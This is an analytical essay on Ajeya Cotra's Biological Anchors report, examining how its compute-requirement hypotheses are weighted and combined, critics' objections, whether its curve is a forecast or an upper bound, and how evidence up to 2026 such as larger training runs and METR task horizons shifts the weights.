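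Defining the requirement as the *least* computation that would work can also cause confusion. If all six hypotheses described routes that work, researchers could take the one that needs the least computation, and the requirement would be the lowest of six amounts. If those amounts were drawn independently from the six curves, the illustration's probability for 2050 would be above 99% instead of 50%. Cotra's sum is right only if each weight is the chance that a hypothesis describes the working route that needs the least computation. She writes of a hypothesis "or a cheaper hypothesis" working, which suggests that she meant this. So an argument that evolution's computation would be enough is not an argument for giving the evolution hypothesis more weight.

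### Are the curves fair?

Cotra treated the two extreme anchors differently. She moved the lifetime curve up by about three orders of magnitude to allow for inefficient machine learning, but left the evolution curve centred on her estimate of the computation evolution used.

Cotra based the first shift partly on a brief comparison of human technologies with their natural counterparts by Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who advised her on the project. He found that the human technologies tend to be about three to five orders of magnitude worse in manufacturing cost and one to three worse in energy consumption. Cotra thought that a lifetime of learning was more like manufacturing a brain than running one. This analogy is loose, and she called the choice of three orders of magnitude somewhat arbitrary.

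She left the evolution curve unchanged, even though she expected researchers to improve on natural selection, and called this an "easy fudge" to make up for computation she might have missed. For example, her estimate covers only nervous systems, but a simulation would also need to model the animals' environment, which might take much more computation.

Cotra did adjust the curves so that each leans towards the middle. The lifetime curve has a longer tail towards large amounts of computation, and the evolution curve has a longer tail towards small amounts. The evolution curve's position is also defensible. If the hypothesis is that machine learning is no better than natural selection, the curve belongs where it is, and anyone who believes researchers can do better should give the hypothesis less weight.

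The same standard counts against Cotra's treatment of the lifetime hypothesis. She shifted its curve toward higher compute partly because models need far more data than people do, then cited the same fact as a reason to give it a weight of only 5%. Once adjusted for a thousandfold inefficiency, the hypothesis predicts that models will need more data than people, so this fact should lower its weight less than it otherwise would. It should still lower the weight somewhat, because the models that had used 100 or 10,000 lifetimes of experience were nowhere near transformative.

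With Cotra's weights, the fudge of moving the evolution curve down by three orders of magnitude adds only about two percentage points to the illustration's forecast for 2050. For a forecaster who accepts Cotra's concession of one third for the long horizon or less and gives evolution 57%, the same shift raises the probability from 27% to 38%.

### One brain estimate behind every curve

Averaging the six anchors cancels less error than averaging six independent estimates would. Five of the curves use the same estimate of the human brain's computing power, and the evolution curve uses a similar estimate for nematodes, tiny worms with about 7,500 synapses. Cotra assumes that each worm's nervous system performs about 10,000 FLOP per second.

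If Cotra's estimates of the computation performed by brains and by nematodes are both too low by a factor of ten, the illustration's probability for 2050 falls from 50% to 38%. If both are too high by a factor of ten, it rises to 61%. If each hypothesis instead had its own independent error of that size, some errors would offset others, and the forecast would typically change by only six or seven percentage points.

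The shared estimate doesn't invalidate the mixture. Each curve already includes uncertainty about the brain, and the sum doesn't require errors to be independent across hypotheses, since at most one of the hypotheses is true. It would be a mistake, however, to treat the six curves as six separate pieces of evidence. The neural network and genome curves also share a formula for how much data a model needs. An error in that formula would affect the neural network curves more than the genome curve, because they extrapolate to a model more than a thousand times the size of GPT-3, while the genome model would have fewer parameters than GPT-3.

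### Roodman's objection

David Roodman reviewed a draft of Cotra's report in April 2020, and his main criticism was that its hypotheses contradict one another. He called her approach "ecumenical" and thought it was pragmatic and humble, but that it threw away information.

His argument starts from the premise that the frameworks all measure the same quantity, the computation needed. With the report's preferred parameter values, they contradict one another. A Bayesian with several uncertain measurements of one quantity multiplies the probability curves together at each point and rescales the result to total 100%, which favours values reasonably compatible with every measurement. Cotra averaged the curves at each point instead, so she never used the constraint that the frameworks have to agree.

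Roodman's main recommendation was that forecasters look for the least implausible way to reconcile the frameworks, perhaps one that combined ideas from several of them, rather than multiply the curves mechanically. His own proposal has two levels of training. The inner level is the training of a single network, or the learning an animal does as it matures. The outer level is the search through possible designs, which AI researchers carry out for networks and evolution carried out for animals. Each step of the outer search requires a whole inner training run.

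In a simplified version of this idea, the total is the number of designs tried multiplied by the computation needed to train each one. Training one design for a human lifetime at the brain's rate takes 1e24 FLOP, and Cotra's total for evolution equals about 1e17 such lifetimes. The lifetime and evolution anchors then become the ends of one scale, which measures how much of evolution's search researchers would have to repeat. This framing is attractive because researchers can at least count the designs they try, but the scale still covers 17 orders of magnitude, so the uncertainty remains.

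Several readers of Roodman's review disagreed with his first premise. One replied that Cotra was estimating the chance that each hypothesis described the first achievable transformative AI. The short and long horizon hypotheses can't both describe it, the reader argued, so requiring them to agree makes no sense. The reader accepted that multiplying would be correct if the anchors were separate sources of information about the same conditions. Another pointed out that Cotra could have divided the evolution figure by her estimate of how much more efficient human-directed training would be, but didn't because the figure wasn't meant as an all-things-considered estimate. A third suggested that her method was Bayesian model averaging, a standard technique in which a forecaster gives each model a probability and uses those probabilities to weight the average of their predictions.

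These replies are right about Cotra's formal definition. "Sent by air" and "sent by sea" are rival explanations, and nobody would multiply their delivery times. But some of her wording fits Roodman's reading. She built the evolution curve by assuming it was the "most informative anchor", and two anchors can both be informative, whereas two contradictory explanations can't both be true. If the weights express how much to trust each anchor as a guide, a weighted average is one of several ways to combine the anchors.

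### Adding curves and multiplying them

Genest and Zidek (1986) reviewed such methods in *Combining Probability Distributions*. Cotra's weighted average has the form of a linear pool. A logarithmic pool raises each curve to the power of its weight, multiplies the results and rescales:

*f*(*c*) ∝ *f*₁(*c*)^*w*₁ × *f*₂(*c*)^*w*₂ × … × *f*₆(*c*)^*w*₆,

where *f*₁(*c*) is the height of the first curve at an amount *c*, and the weights add up to 1. Roodman's rule for independent measurements raises every curve to the power of 1, so the combined curve becomes narrower with each one added.

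If two bell curves of equal width are centred on the lifetime median of 1e28 FLOP and the evolution median of 1e41, and they get equal weights, both ways of multiplying them put the peak halfway between in orders of magnitude, at about 3e34. Roodman acknowledged that this result is odd and described the estimate as appearing in the "no-man's-land" between the measurements. If each curve has a standard deviation of four orders of magnitude, each puts only 2.7% of its probability between 1e34 and 1e35. The average also puts 2.7% there, but Roodman's rule puts 14% there.

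Whether multiplying the curves is reasonable depends on their widths. If each has a standard deviation of one order of magnitude, the product would peak 6.5 standard deviations from both centres, at an amount that is practically impossible under either curve. A sensible person who got two such measurements would conclude that at least one instrument was broken and then estimate which one, which brings back probabilities for rival hypotheses. In the toy example, the ranges of hypotheses A and B don't overlap, so the product is zero everywhere and can't be rescaled into a probability distribution.

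The table applies all three methods to the six bell curves and keeps the 10% catch-all. The two methods that multiply leave only one curve to shift, so their results assume that algorithms improve at the medium horizon's rate.

| Method | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted average (linear pool) | 11% | 50% | 76% |
| Logarithmic pool with Cotra's weights | 6% to 7% | 52% | 80% |
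| Multiplying all six curves in full | below 0.1% | 66% | 90% |

The logarithmic pool nearly reproduces the medium horizon curve and gives about the same probability for 2050 as the average. It gives early dates less probability because the lifetime hypothesis no longer adds a separate peak. Multiplying the six distributions in full makes the probability of early dates vanish, which isn't credible because the method assumes the anchors are independent measurements, but they all depend on much the same estimate of what a brain does.

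A logarithmic pool has one advantage over an average. If new evidence rules out some amounts of computation, the forecaster can update each curve before combining them, or update the combined curve, and get the same result. With an average, the two results match only if the forecaster also updates the weights, as Cotra did by judgement after her truncation.

A forecaster could also discard any hypotheses that the evidence rules out and present the rest side by side, without combining them. In the illustration, the median is about 2029 under the lifetime hypothesis, 2037 under the short horizon, the mid-2040s under both the genome and the medium horizon, about 2063 under the long horizon and about 2078 under evolution. These separate dates are easier to interpret than one broad curve. But Open Philanthropy had to decide how much to spend on the possibility of transformative AI arriving early,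 and a list of six dates doesn't give the probability of that.

### One quantity divided into three

The three neural network hypotheses cover different ranges of one continuous quantity, horizon length. Cotra divided the span from one second to a billion seconds into three ranges of three orders of magnitude each, a division she called "somewhat arbitrary". A simpler approach would be to replace the three weights with one probability curve over horizon length.

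Cotra's weights already imply such a curve, but with abrupt steps. If each weight is spread evenly over its range, each order of magnitude gets 6.7 percentage points in the short range, 10 in the medium range and 5 in the long range. The probability therefore halves at 11.6 days, where the medium range meets the long range. She gives no reason to think a horizon of 11 days is twice as plausible as one of 12 days.

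A bell curve centred on about 4.6 hours, with a standard deviation of 2.4 orders of magnitude, reproduces the 20%, 30% and 15% without the steps. Using it in the illustration changes the forecast for 2050 by less than one percentage point. The advantage is that forecasters could debate one central value and one width, and evidence about the share of slow skills would shift the whole curve instead of moving weight across an arbitrary boundary.

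The continuous version may also explain why Epoch AI's medians differ from Cotra's. The middles of the three slices are exactly three orders of magnitude apart, so the medians for computation should be too, or nearly so. Cotra's are about 3.5 orders apart (1e31, 3e34 and 1e38), and Epoch AI's are about 2.5 apart (1e32, 3e34 and 1e37). Both sets would fit calculated values close to 3e31, 3e34 and 3e37 if Cotra rounded the outer two away from the middle one and Epoch AI rounded them toward it.

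A single curve would also make it easier to include Cotra's expectation that researchers will get better at shortening horizons. If the curve's centre fell by a factor of ten each decade from 2020, the probability for 2050 in the illustration would rise from about 51% to 65%. That increase is probably too large, because her separate allowance for better algorithms may already cover some of the same improvement.

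### How the list affects the weights

The choice of slices can influence the weights. Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, found that people's probabilities are biased towards an equal share for each category they are shown. They suggested that people start with equal probabilities and adjust them too little. The bias was smaller among people who knew more about the subject, but even leading experts in decision analysis showed it.

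This explanation fits Cotra's case well because she began with equal weights, which depend on which hypotheses are listed. The next table shows what equal weights would have given if she had divided the neural network hypotheses differently and kept the 90% total.

| Division of the neural network hypotheses | Lifetime's weight | All neural network weights | By 2030 | By 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
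| One hypothesis | 22.5% | 22.5% | 17% | 51% |
| Three slices (Cotra) | 15% | 45% | 15% | 51% |
| Nine slices of one order of magnitude | 7.5% | 67.5% | 13% | 51% |

The probability for 2050 doesn't change, because the neural network hypotheses as a group have about the same chance of being affordable by then as the other three combined. The probability for 2030 does change, because dividing the possibilities into more hypotheses takes weight away from the lifetime hypothesis. Cotra gave that hypothesis a weight far from an equal share, so the bias has probably not determined her figure. To check, a forecaster could estimate the weights again after dividing the possibilities into a different number of hypotheses, and see whether the answers agreed.

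The stability of the 2050 figure is less reassuring than it looks. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* notes that the combined distribution covers more than 20 orders of magnitude, and doubts that the report should reduce anyone's uncertainty about dates by much. A crude test supports this doubt for the median. If a forecaster ignores the six hypotheses and spreads the 90% evenly over every order of magnitude from 1e23 to 1e45 FLOP, the illustration still gives 50% by 2050, with algorithms improving at the medium horizon's rate.

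The flat distribution gives quite different results at either end, with 23% by 2030 instead of 11%, and 67% by 2100 instead of 76%. The anchors and weights therefore add information, mostly by making the extremes less likely. The comparison slightly favors the flat distribution, because the forecaster needed something like the anchors to know where the range should end.

### Lin's missing architecture

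A valid method of averaging can't determine how much probability belongs outside the anchors. Jennifer Lin argued in an external review, written in April 2022 and later posted as *A review of the Bio Anchors report*, that this probability could matter more than the rest of the calculation. She gave reasons to doubt that the architectures of 2022 would scale to artificial general intelligence. She also argued that using as much computation as evolution did may achieve nothing, because nobody knows how to specify the right set of designs to search.

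In the comments on the post, one reader described the disagreement as three different guesses at the probability that the brain has some special architecture that neither current algorithms nor any imitation of evolution researchers could set up would reach. Lin put it at about 50% and Cotra at about 10%, while the commenter thought even 5% was generous. Lin accepted this description. She called the amount of "special sauce" in the brain a free parameter and said that people who think it is large may be basically unmoved by Cotra's calculation.

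The sum is valid with any of these figures, although a catch-all of 50% nearly halves the forecast for 2050. The objection shows that careful work on the six weights is of little use to someone who gives the catch-all half the probability. Lin asked for more research on the catch-all's probability and called her reasons for thinking it large preliminary.

### Averaging the framework with other models

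In his comment on *Draft report on AI timelines*, Kokotajlo called it a mistake to treat Cotra's whole framework as one model among several and average its date with others, as some forecasters do. His example was someone who takes the midpoint between a date from Cotra's model and one from extrapolating gross world product. He thought people should instead derive their dates from variations on Cotra's model, extend it to include whatever else they considered important, and adjust the result for anything left out.

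This is close to Roodman's advice to settle disagreements inside a single framework. That advice works well when the rival evidence concerns one of the framework's inputs. In Cotra's model, for instance, economic growth already affects how much a project can spend, so averaging in a date based on growth may count the same evidence twice. The advice is less helpful for doubts about the framework itself, such as whether transformative AI will arrive once someone can afford to train it.

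Another objection is that, because the framework is so flexible, people can choose inputs to match a date they already believe. Kokotajlo faced this objection over his median forecast of about 2030. He replied that working with the model had changed his intuition, and that the intuition had not come first.

Holden Karnofsky, in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (2021), described the framework more modestly as a tool for informing timelines. That leaves room for outside evidence, but a forecaster still has to combine the two by weighting probabilities, not by taking the midpoint of two dates. The weight on Cotra's framework should be the probability that it is adequate, and the outside figure should be the forecast for the case in which it isn't. If a forecaster gives the framework an 80% chance of being adequate, and transformative AI a 20% chance of arriving by 2050 if it isn't, the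 illustration's 50% becomes 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 20% = 44%.

Kokotajlo's argument also defends only part of the report. According to *Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors* (2026), his main improvement to the model was to replace the biological anchors with his own estimate of the computation required, which the post considers the hard part of the problem. A forecaster can therefore follow his advice to build everything on Cotra's framework without averaging the anchors.

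## Is the resulting curve a forecast or only a late bound?

Cotra's curve gives the probability that a project can afford to train a transformative model by each year. Transformative AI could arrive later if something other than computation holds it up, or earlier if somebody finds a cheaper way to build it. People who quote the curve as a forecast assume that these possibilities roughly balance, while those who treat it as a late bound assume that the true date is probably earlier. Cotra cautiously offered it as a forecast, but Karnofsky, then Open Philanthropy's chief executive, recommended it to sceptics as a bound.

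### No place for a cheaper method

The mixture assigns 10% to a compute requirement larger than every anchor's estimate, which adds nothing to the probability of transformative AI this century, but it reserves no probability for a new method that needs far less compute than the anchors' estimates. The lifetime curve does extend down to small amounts of compute, but it describes the methods of 2020. Later inventions can reduce the requirement only through gradual improvement in algorithms, which Cotra capped at two to five orders of magnitude.

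Suppose the medium horizon hypothesis is right about the compute requirement in 2020, and in 2035 somebody invents a different method that needs only 1e28 FLOP. With Cotra's inputs, the largest project could afford about 2e29 FLOP that year, so it could use the method immediately. The model would still put the median requirement at about 1e33 FLOP, because it allows only five halvings between 2025 and 2035. Cotra's broad reading of the hypotheses covers unfamiliar methods that need about as much compute as an anchor predicts, but not an invention that makes the 2020 requirement irrelevant.

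Companies' failure to produce TAI with small training runs was a good reason to treat the two ends differently in 2020, but it has no bearing on what researchers might invent in the 2030s or 2040s.

### Cotra's central estimate

*Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* quotes passages in which Cotra discussed this problem. She argued that by the time a project can afford one huge training run, somebody may well have built TAI, either that way or by a cheaper route. Her model covers only one of many paths, so its probabilities should be too low if everything else in it is right. Some of her technical advisers were fairly confident that the probabilities were too low.

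She also expected the model to overstate the probability for a date as early as 2025, because a project that could pay for the computation might still lack data or need time for safety testing and regulatory approval. She expected it to understate the probability for a date such as 2075, because researchers would probably have found an entirely different path by then. On balance she read the curve as a "rough central estimate", but admitted that she was combining many considerations in her head that a better analysis would handle separately.

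Two of them are easy to separate in the bell-curve illustration. Suppose TAI arrives five years after a project can afford the computation, and that each year after 2025 there is also a 1% chance that somebody invents a method cheap enough to use at once. If P(*t*) is the original curve, the new one is

1 − (1 − P(*t* − 5)) × 0.99^(*t* − 2025).

Both numbers are invented. The table shows their effects separately and together.

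| Assumption | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original illustration | 11% | 50% | 76% | 2050 |
| Five-year delay | 6% | 44% | 76% | 2055 |
| 1% a year for a cheaper method | 16% | 61% | 89% | 2043 |
| Both | 10% | 56% | 89% | 2047 |

With both changes, the early probability falls slightly and the later ones rise, as Cotra expected. The errors cancel at 2050 if a five-year delay is combined with an annual chance of about 0.5%, or a ten-year delay with an annual chance of about 1.2%. Nobody has good estimates of the delay or the annual chance, so Cotra's judgement that the curve is central is reasonable, but little evidence supports it.

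Some forecasters have put such factors into the weights instead. In *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines*, Marius Hobbhahn adjusted his weights to allow for wars, pandemics, economic disruption and unknown problems. He told readers to ignore the weights and look only at the final distribution, which is sensible because a weight adjusted for the risk of war is no longer the probability that a claim about computation is true. Adding a separate delay for these factors would keep the two judgements apart.

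### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies AI risk, thought the whole calculation was uninformative about when transformative AI would arrive. He argued this in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, a December 2021 essay written as an imaginary dialogue with Open Philanthropy and earlier forecasters.

Yudkowsky argued that the date depends on how much computation is available, how much researchers know, and how much computation they need at that level of knowledge. Only the amount available follows a trend that anyone can extrapolate. He thought the brain was a poor guide to the amount needed, because a machine will use computation very differently. He compared using the brain this way to forecasting AI by asking when computers will have about 20 watts of power, the amount a brain runs on, which nobody would do.

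His historical example was the roboticist Hans Moravec, who estimated in 1988 that the brain performs about 1e13 operations per second and predicted strong AI for around 2010. Supercomputers had passed that speed by 2010, but strong AI had not arrived.

Yudkowsky thought that combining several estimates of this kind could not rescue them. If the first transformative system uses a method that none of the anchors describes, the weights only settle how to average six irrelevant numbers. A forecaster who partly agrees could write

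P(*t*) = *q* × A(*t*) + (1 − *q*) × B(*t*),

where A(*t*) is the forecast from the anchors, *q* is the probability that they describe the method that succeeds, and B(*t*) is the forecast if they don't. Two of the sets of weights compared earlier gave 70% and 27% for 2050, a gap of 43 percentage points. If *q* is 30%, the gap shrinks to 13 points, and if *q* is zero it disappears.

Yudkowsky also believed that the curve's dates were too late. In the dialogue, his imagined opponent points out a tension between this and his main argument. The curve is a soft upper bound, a date by which TAI will probably have arrived, if the expensive route would work, but it could just as easily be too early if that route might not work. Yudkowsky conceded that the objection had some merit and split his claim in two. He wrote that we can learn very little about dates from the calculation, and that his own separate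 view of AI implies that Cotra's dates are too late.

### Karnofsky's reply

Karnofsky replied that Cotra had not assumed TAI would come from scaling up 2020 methods. He thought dramatically new approaches were a real possibility, but saw no reason to be confident that one would dominate by 2040, since deep learning had produced most of the breakthroughs of the previous decade.

In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky considered it almost certain that nobody would build TAI by the brute-force training that Cotra modelled. He expected narrow systems to spread through the economy, attract money and data, and gradually become more general, without any single decisive training run. He argued that Cotra's model can't identify the most likely year because, unlike climate models, which try to include every major influence on temperature, it leaves out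 influences that are almost certain to be significant.

Karnofsky's main conclusion from the calculation was that computation would become extremely plentiful. By 2060, a project could afford some of the largest training runs anyone could imagine needing, and researchers would have had 40 years to solve the other problems.

This answer changes the formula. If the expensive route would work, it competes with the other routes, and TAI arrives by whichever is ready earliest. Setting delays aside and treating the routes as independent, the probability is

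P(*t*) = 1 − (1 − A(*t*)) × (1 − B(*t*)),

where B(*t*) is now the chance that some other route has succeeded by year *t*. The result can't be lower than A(*t*). The weights also keep most of their influence. If the other routes have a 30% chance of succeeding by 2050, the 43-point gap shrinks only to 30 points, even though the expensive route may never be used.

The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether the compute-heavy route would work. Yudkowsky suspected that a model with GPT-3's architecture would stop improving not far above GPT-3's level, however large it became. Karnofsky didn't think that exact architecture would produce TAI, but he considered something fairly close to it a strong contender, especially with decades to improve it, an assumption he described as "tentative and probably true". Cotra's 10% catch-all covers part of this doubt, so a reader who raises it to 50%,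 as Lin did, gets a much weaker bound.

### Is the true date probably earlier?

The curve is a late bound only if there is a route that works and methods needing less computation save more time than obstacles other than computation add. Karnofsky's own probabilities suggest that he was not sure the savings would be larger. The table compares his probabilities with Cotra's curve, using the illustration for 2060.

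| TAI by | Cotra's curve | Karnofsky's probability | Range he found understandable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2036 | 18% | at least 10% | 10% to 50% |
| 2060 | 61% | 50% | 25% to 75% |
| 2100 | 78% | about 67% | 33% to 90% |

If the curve were a strict late bound, his probabilities for 2060 and 2100 should be at least as high as Cotra's, but they are about 11 points lower. He explained that he would be in "mild surprise" if TAI had not arrived by 2060, which he would normally translate into a 60% to 65% probability that it arrives by then. He lowered that figure because he thought such a dramatic claim carried a burden of proof. This is a legitimate judgement, but it means he used the curve to limit the range of reasonable opinions rather than as a minimum for his own probability.

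His confidence about 2100 also relied on the evolution anchor, since by then a project should be able to afford as much computation as all animals in history performed. *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report* questions whether that amount is an upper bound, because simulating the animals' environment would take extra computation. In the illustration, raising evolution's requirement a thousandfold lowers the chance that a project can afford it by 2100 from 54% to 25%. The whole forecast falls by only three percentage points, because the hypothesis has a weight of 10%. The objection therefore weakens the claim that even the highest anchor will be affordable by 2100 much more than it changes the forecast.

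Yudkowsky argued for an earlier date on the grounds that knowledge accumulates and researchers look for the route that takes the fewest resources and the least time. In about 2006, he rejected an estimate that AI would need as much computation as evolution used, then put at roughly 1e43 operations. He thought the figure was far too high. He hadn't foreseen gradient descent, but he thought that copying evolution appealed only to people with no idea how to design a mind. He reckoned that gradient descent had since cut the computation needed by about ten orders of magnitude, and that later methods would bring it closer to what one brain uses. Cotra's caps rule out another reduction of that size.

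The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander reviewed the dispute in *Biological Anchors* (2022). He found Yudkowsky's point about sudden new paradigms persuasive, but thought it was mainly a reason for more uncertainty. If deep learning can't produce TAI, the necessary idea could take decades or centuries to arrive, and it could need more computation than deep learning does. Moravec had expected AI too soon, partly because he didn't know how much computation training would take. Yudkowsky therefore had the harder task of showing that Cotra's forecast would instead be too late.

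Alexander gave more weight to a comment by the researcher Carl Shulman, who argued that growth in computation had driven most progress in AI, partly by letting researchers run more experiments. On this view, new paradigms tend to appear once there is enough computation to try them, so knowing how much computation people can afford helps predict the date even when nobody can predict the method. The mathematician Vanessa Kosoy noted that this could justify the anchors as upper bounds. If researchers quickly find the best algorithm for whatever computation they have, they should match biology by the time they have as much computation as biology used. She was suspicious of one assumption behind this, that computation and performance would be smoothly related across very different algorithms.

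Paul Christiano's comparison of chess programs shows why that assumption matters. Modern software could have matched the winner of the 1995 computer championship with about 1/50 of the computation, and modern hardware would have cut the cost by far more than a factor of 1,000. But old software basically could not reach the 2015 standard at any scale. TAI is more like the 2015 standard, because no 2020 program could do what it requires. A steady halving of the computation required may therefore be a poor model of new methods. However, according to Astral Codex Ten, no paradigm shift of the kind Yudkowsky predicted had occurred by 2026.

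Alexander changed his mind very little. Cotra's dates were close to the average of the surveys and forecasts he already trusted, and Yudkowsky had declined to give a distribution to compare with hers.

### One curve, two decisions

Later writers have often quoted the curve as a forecast. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), for example, lists it among AI timeline forecasts, with a median of 2052. By contrast, Epoch AI's Direct Approach produces an explicit upper bound. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), it derives the bound on training computation for TAI from the observed relation between computation and performance, without biological anchors. Cotra's mixture is harder to classify, because she called the long horizon a conservative default but gave more weight to the medium horizon as her best guess.

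Whether the curve is a forecast or only a late bound can change a decision. Suppose a foundation is considering two programmes that cost $10 million each. One, emergency preparations, would be worth $25 million if TAI arrives by 2050 and nothing otherwise. The other, a slow education programme, would be worth $25 million if TAI has not arrived by then and nothing if it has.

If the foundation treats the illustration's 50% as its own probability, each programme has an expected value of $12.5 million and is worth funding. If it treats the 50% as a late bound, the chance of TAI by 2050 is at least 50%. The preparations are then worth at least $12.5 million and are still worth funding, but the education programme is worth at most $12.5 million. It covers its cost only if the chance of no TAI by 2050 is at least 40%, which the bound can't guarantee. Adding the 1% annual chance of a cheaper method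 lowers the chance of no TAI by 2050 to 39% and the education programme's expected value to about $9.7 million, which is less than it costs.

Karnofsky accepted this one-sidedness. He wrote that if people already expect TAI early on other grounds, the report gives them no positive reason to change their minds. He valued it mainly as an answer to people who assume that TAI is far off and can be ignored.

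## What has happened since 2020 to the case for each weight?

Some evidence since 2020 favors the hypotheses that need more computation, and some favors those that need less. Companies have done training runs thousands of times larger than GPT-3's without producing TAI, which counts against the hypotheses that need the least computation. But the systems they trained can do software work that takes people hours or days, which suggests that TAI may not need training with months of feedback.

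### Repeating the truncation for 2026

Transformative AI, as Cotra defined it to Filan, would mean economic growth of about 32% a year. Growth had not come close to that rate by November 2026, which is the premise of the update below.

In 2020 Cotra removed amounts of computation that companies had already tried or could easily afford. Repeating this for 2026 requires the size of the largest training run, converted into the amount that would have achieved the same result with 2020 algorithms. Epoch AI estimated in September 2025 that xAI had used about 5e26 FLOP to train Grok 4. Astral Codex Ten gives an estimate, based on Epoch AI's data, that better algorithms make computation three times as effective each year. If a company does a run of Grok 4's size with the algorithms of 2026, the 2020 equivalent is

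5e26 × 3⁶ ≈ 3.6e29 FLOP.

That is 36 times the lifetime median and about a thirtieth of the short horizon median in Cotra's report.

Cotra let the market argument fade out between the size of AlphaStar's training run and that of a run costing $10 billion. At the price she projected for 2026, a run of Grok 4's size costs a little under $1 billion, so starting the fade there makes it span one order of magnitude instead of four. The table truncates the earlier bell curves this way, then updates the weights by Bayes' rule, using the share of each curve that remains. It is an illustration, not anyone's forecast.

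| Hypothesis | Cotra's weight | Share surviving (3× a year) | New weight, 1.7× a year | New weight, 3× a year | New weight, 5× a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 5% | 30% | 2.5% | 1.8% | 1.3% |
| Short horizon | 20% | 59% | 16.5% | 14.5% | 12.3% |
| Genome | 10% | 81% | 10.1% | 9.8% | 9.4% |
| Medium horizon | 30% | 87% | 31.6% | 31.7% | 31.3% |
| Long horizon | 15% | 98% | 16.8% | 17.9% | 19.1% |
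| Evolution | 10% | almost 100% | 11.3% | 12.2% | 13.3% |
| Catch-all | 10% | 100% | 11.3% | 12.2% | 13.4% |

The slowest rate matches the 16-month halving time that Hernandez and Brown measured for image classifiers between 2012 and 2019, the main evidence Cotra used. The fastest rate is an arbitrary high value. According to Astral Codex Ten, later research found that the apparent speed of algorithmic progress varies about tenfold between easy and hard tasks, so a wide range is reasonable.

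At any of these rates, the lifetime hypothesis loses about half its weight or more, and the short horizon loses between 3 and 8 percentage points. The medium horizon hardly changes, because its losses are about average. The long horizon, evolution and the catch-all gain weight only because the others lose it. New work on evolution has mostly been about where its curve should be. For example, *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* reviews criticisms of the 1e41 estimate and adds an alternative based on thermodynamics.

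The calculation probably exaggerates the losses. Cotra had already removed the lowest amounts once, and an efficiency gain in predicting text may not carry over fully to a transformative task. She also limited algorithmic savings under the lifetime and short horizon hypotheses to two orders of magnitude, while tripling every year for six years gives almost three. If her limit is right, the lifetime hypothesis keeps 2.3% and the short horizon hypothesis keeps 16%.

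Another problem is the delay between training a model and seeing its effect on the economy. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, Scott Alexander gave only a 50% chance that less than ten years will pass between AI being able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and AI actually doing half of them. If the delay is that long, slow economic growth in 2026 is weak evidence about the most recent training runs. It is better evidence about the runs of 2020 to 2023, but those were much smaller.

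By itself, the truncation makes TAI harder to reach. In the illustration, changing both the curves and the weights raises the median requirement from about 1.6e35 to about 4e36 FLOP.

### What the abilities of recent systems suggest

The best-known measurements of longer tasks come from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems and now employs Cotra. METR gives a model software tasks and estimates its time horizon, which is how long a human expert takes on tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists horizons of 4 minutes for GPT-4 (released March 2023), 40 minutes for o1 (December 2024), 3 hours for GPT-5 (August 2025) and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026).

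The last figure is very uncertain, with a confidence interval from about 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of METR's hardest tasks, leaving few tasks hard enough to measure its limit. According to Cotra's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026), the suite had 19 software tasks that would take a person more than eight hours, and Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time but only four reliably.

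The tasks are also tidier than most work. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's own list of differences, which includes automatic scoring, no interaction with other agents and few penalties for mistakes. A 12-hour horizon on METR's tasks therefore doesn't mean that a model can do a typical 12-hour office assignment. Witkin concludes that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. That goes too far, since models now complete many of the hour-long tasks they failed at in 2023.

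### Task length is not effective horizon length

METR's time horizon describes what a trained model can do, while Cotra's effective horizon length describes how quickly feedback arrives, on average, during training. So a model can have a long time horizon and a short effective horizon length.

For example, suppose 99% of a model's training examples give feedback after one second and 1% are tasks that last 12 subjective hours. The average is

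0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 43,200 ≈ 433 seconds,

or about seven minutes. This is in Cotra's short range, even though the model has practised 12-hour tasks. It might also learn to do them with no such practice, by chaining together short steps. The time an expert takes is not the model's subjective time either, because the two may solve the problem in different ways.

Astral Codex Ten misses this distinction when it treats METR's results as ruling out the "seconds" anchor because models can already do tasks that take people seconds. The short horizon hypothesis is that a brain-scale network could become transformative through training with quick feedback, using a median of 1e31 FLOP, not that doing such tasks is transformative. The largest run in the illustration is almost 30 times smaller than that, so companies have tested only the lower part of the curve.

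Task length still gives some evidence about training. Cotra's long horizon default assumed that researchers had no shortcut for teaching slow skills. If models trained mostly on quick feedback can do day-long tasks, some of the shortcuts she described in 2020 seem to work, at least for software. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) makes a similar claim about very large software tasks whose results are easy to check. Cotra's examples were a web browser and a C compiler, which would take a person weeks or months to write. AI agents wrote them imperfectly, but better than most people expected.

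She also argued in Planned Obsolescence that longer human tasks are easier to divide. Several people can't usefully debug one failing test together, but they can split up a month-long project, and almost nobody does a project lasting years without milestones. If that were completely true, an AI that reliably did 80-hour tasks could make continuous progress on a project of any size, with some copies managing others. Training would then hardly need year-long feedback, and the case for the long horizon would be much weaker.

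Cotra doubted that this would fully work. Dividing a six-month project so cleanly that nobody needs to understand the whole might take two months. Her possible exception was a mathematician who struggles with one conjecture for a year. Mathematics has since become one of AI's strongest subjects. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes the best models as superhuman at it, and reports that a mathematician at Anthropic claimed to have proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude. Even if the proof holds, success in mathematics is weaker evidence about work whose value becomes clear only after months, because proofs are unusually easy to check.

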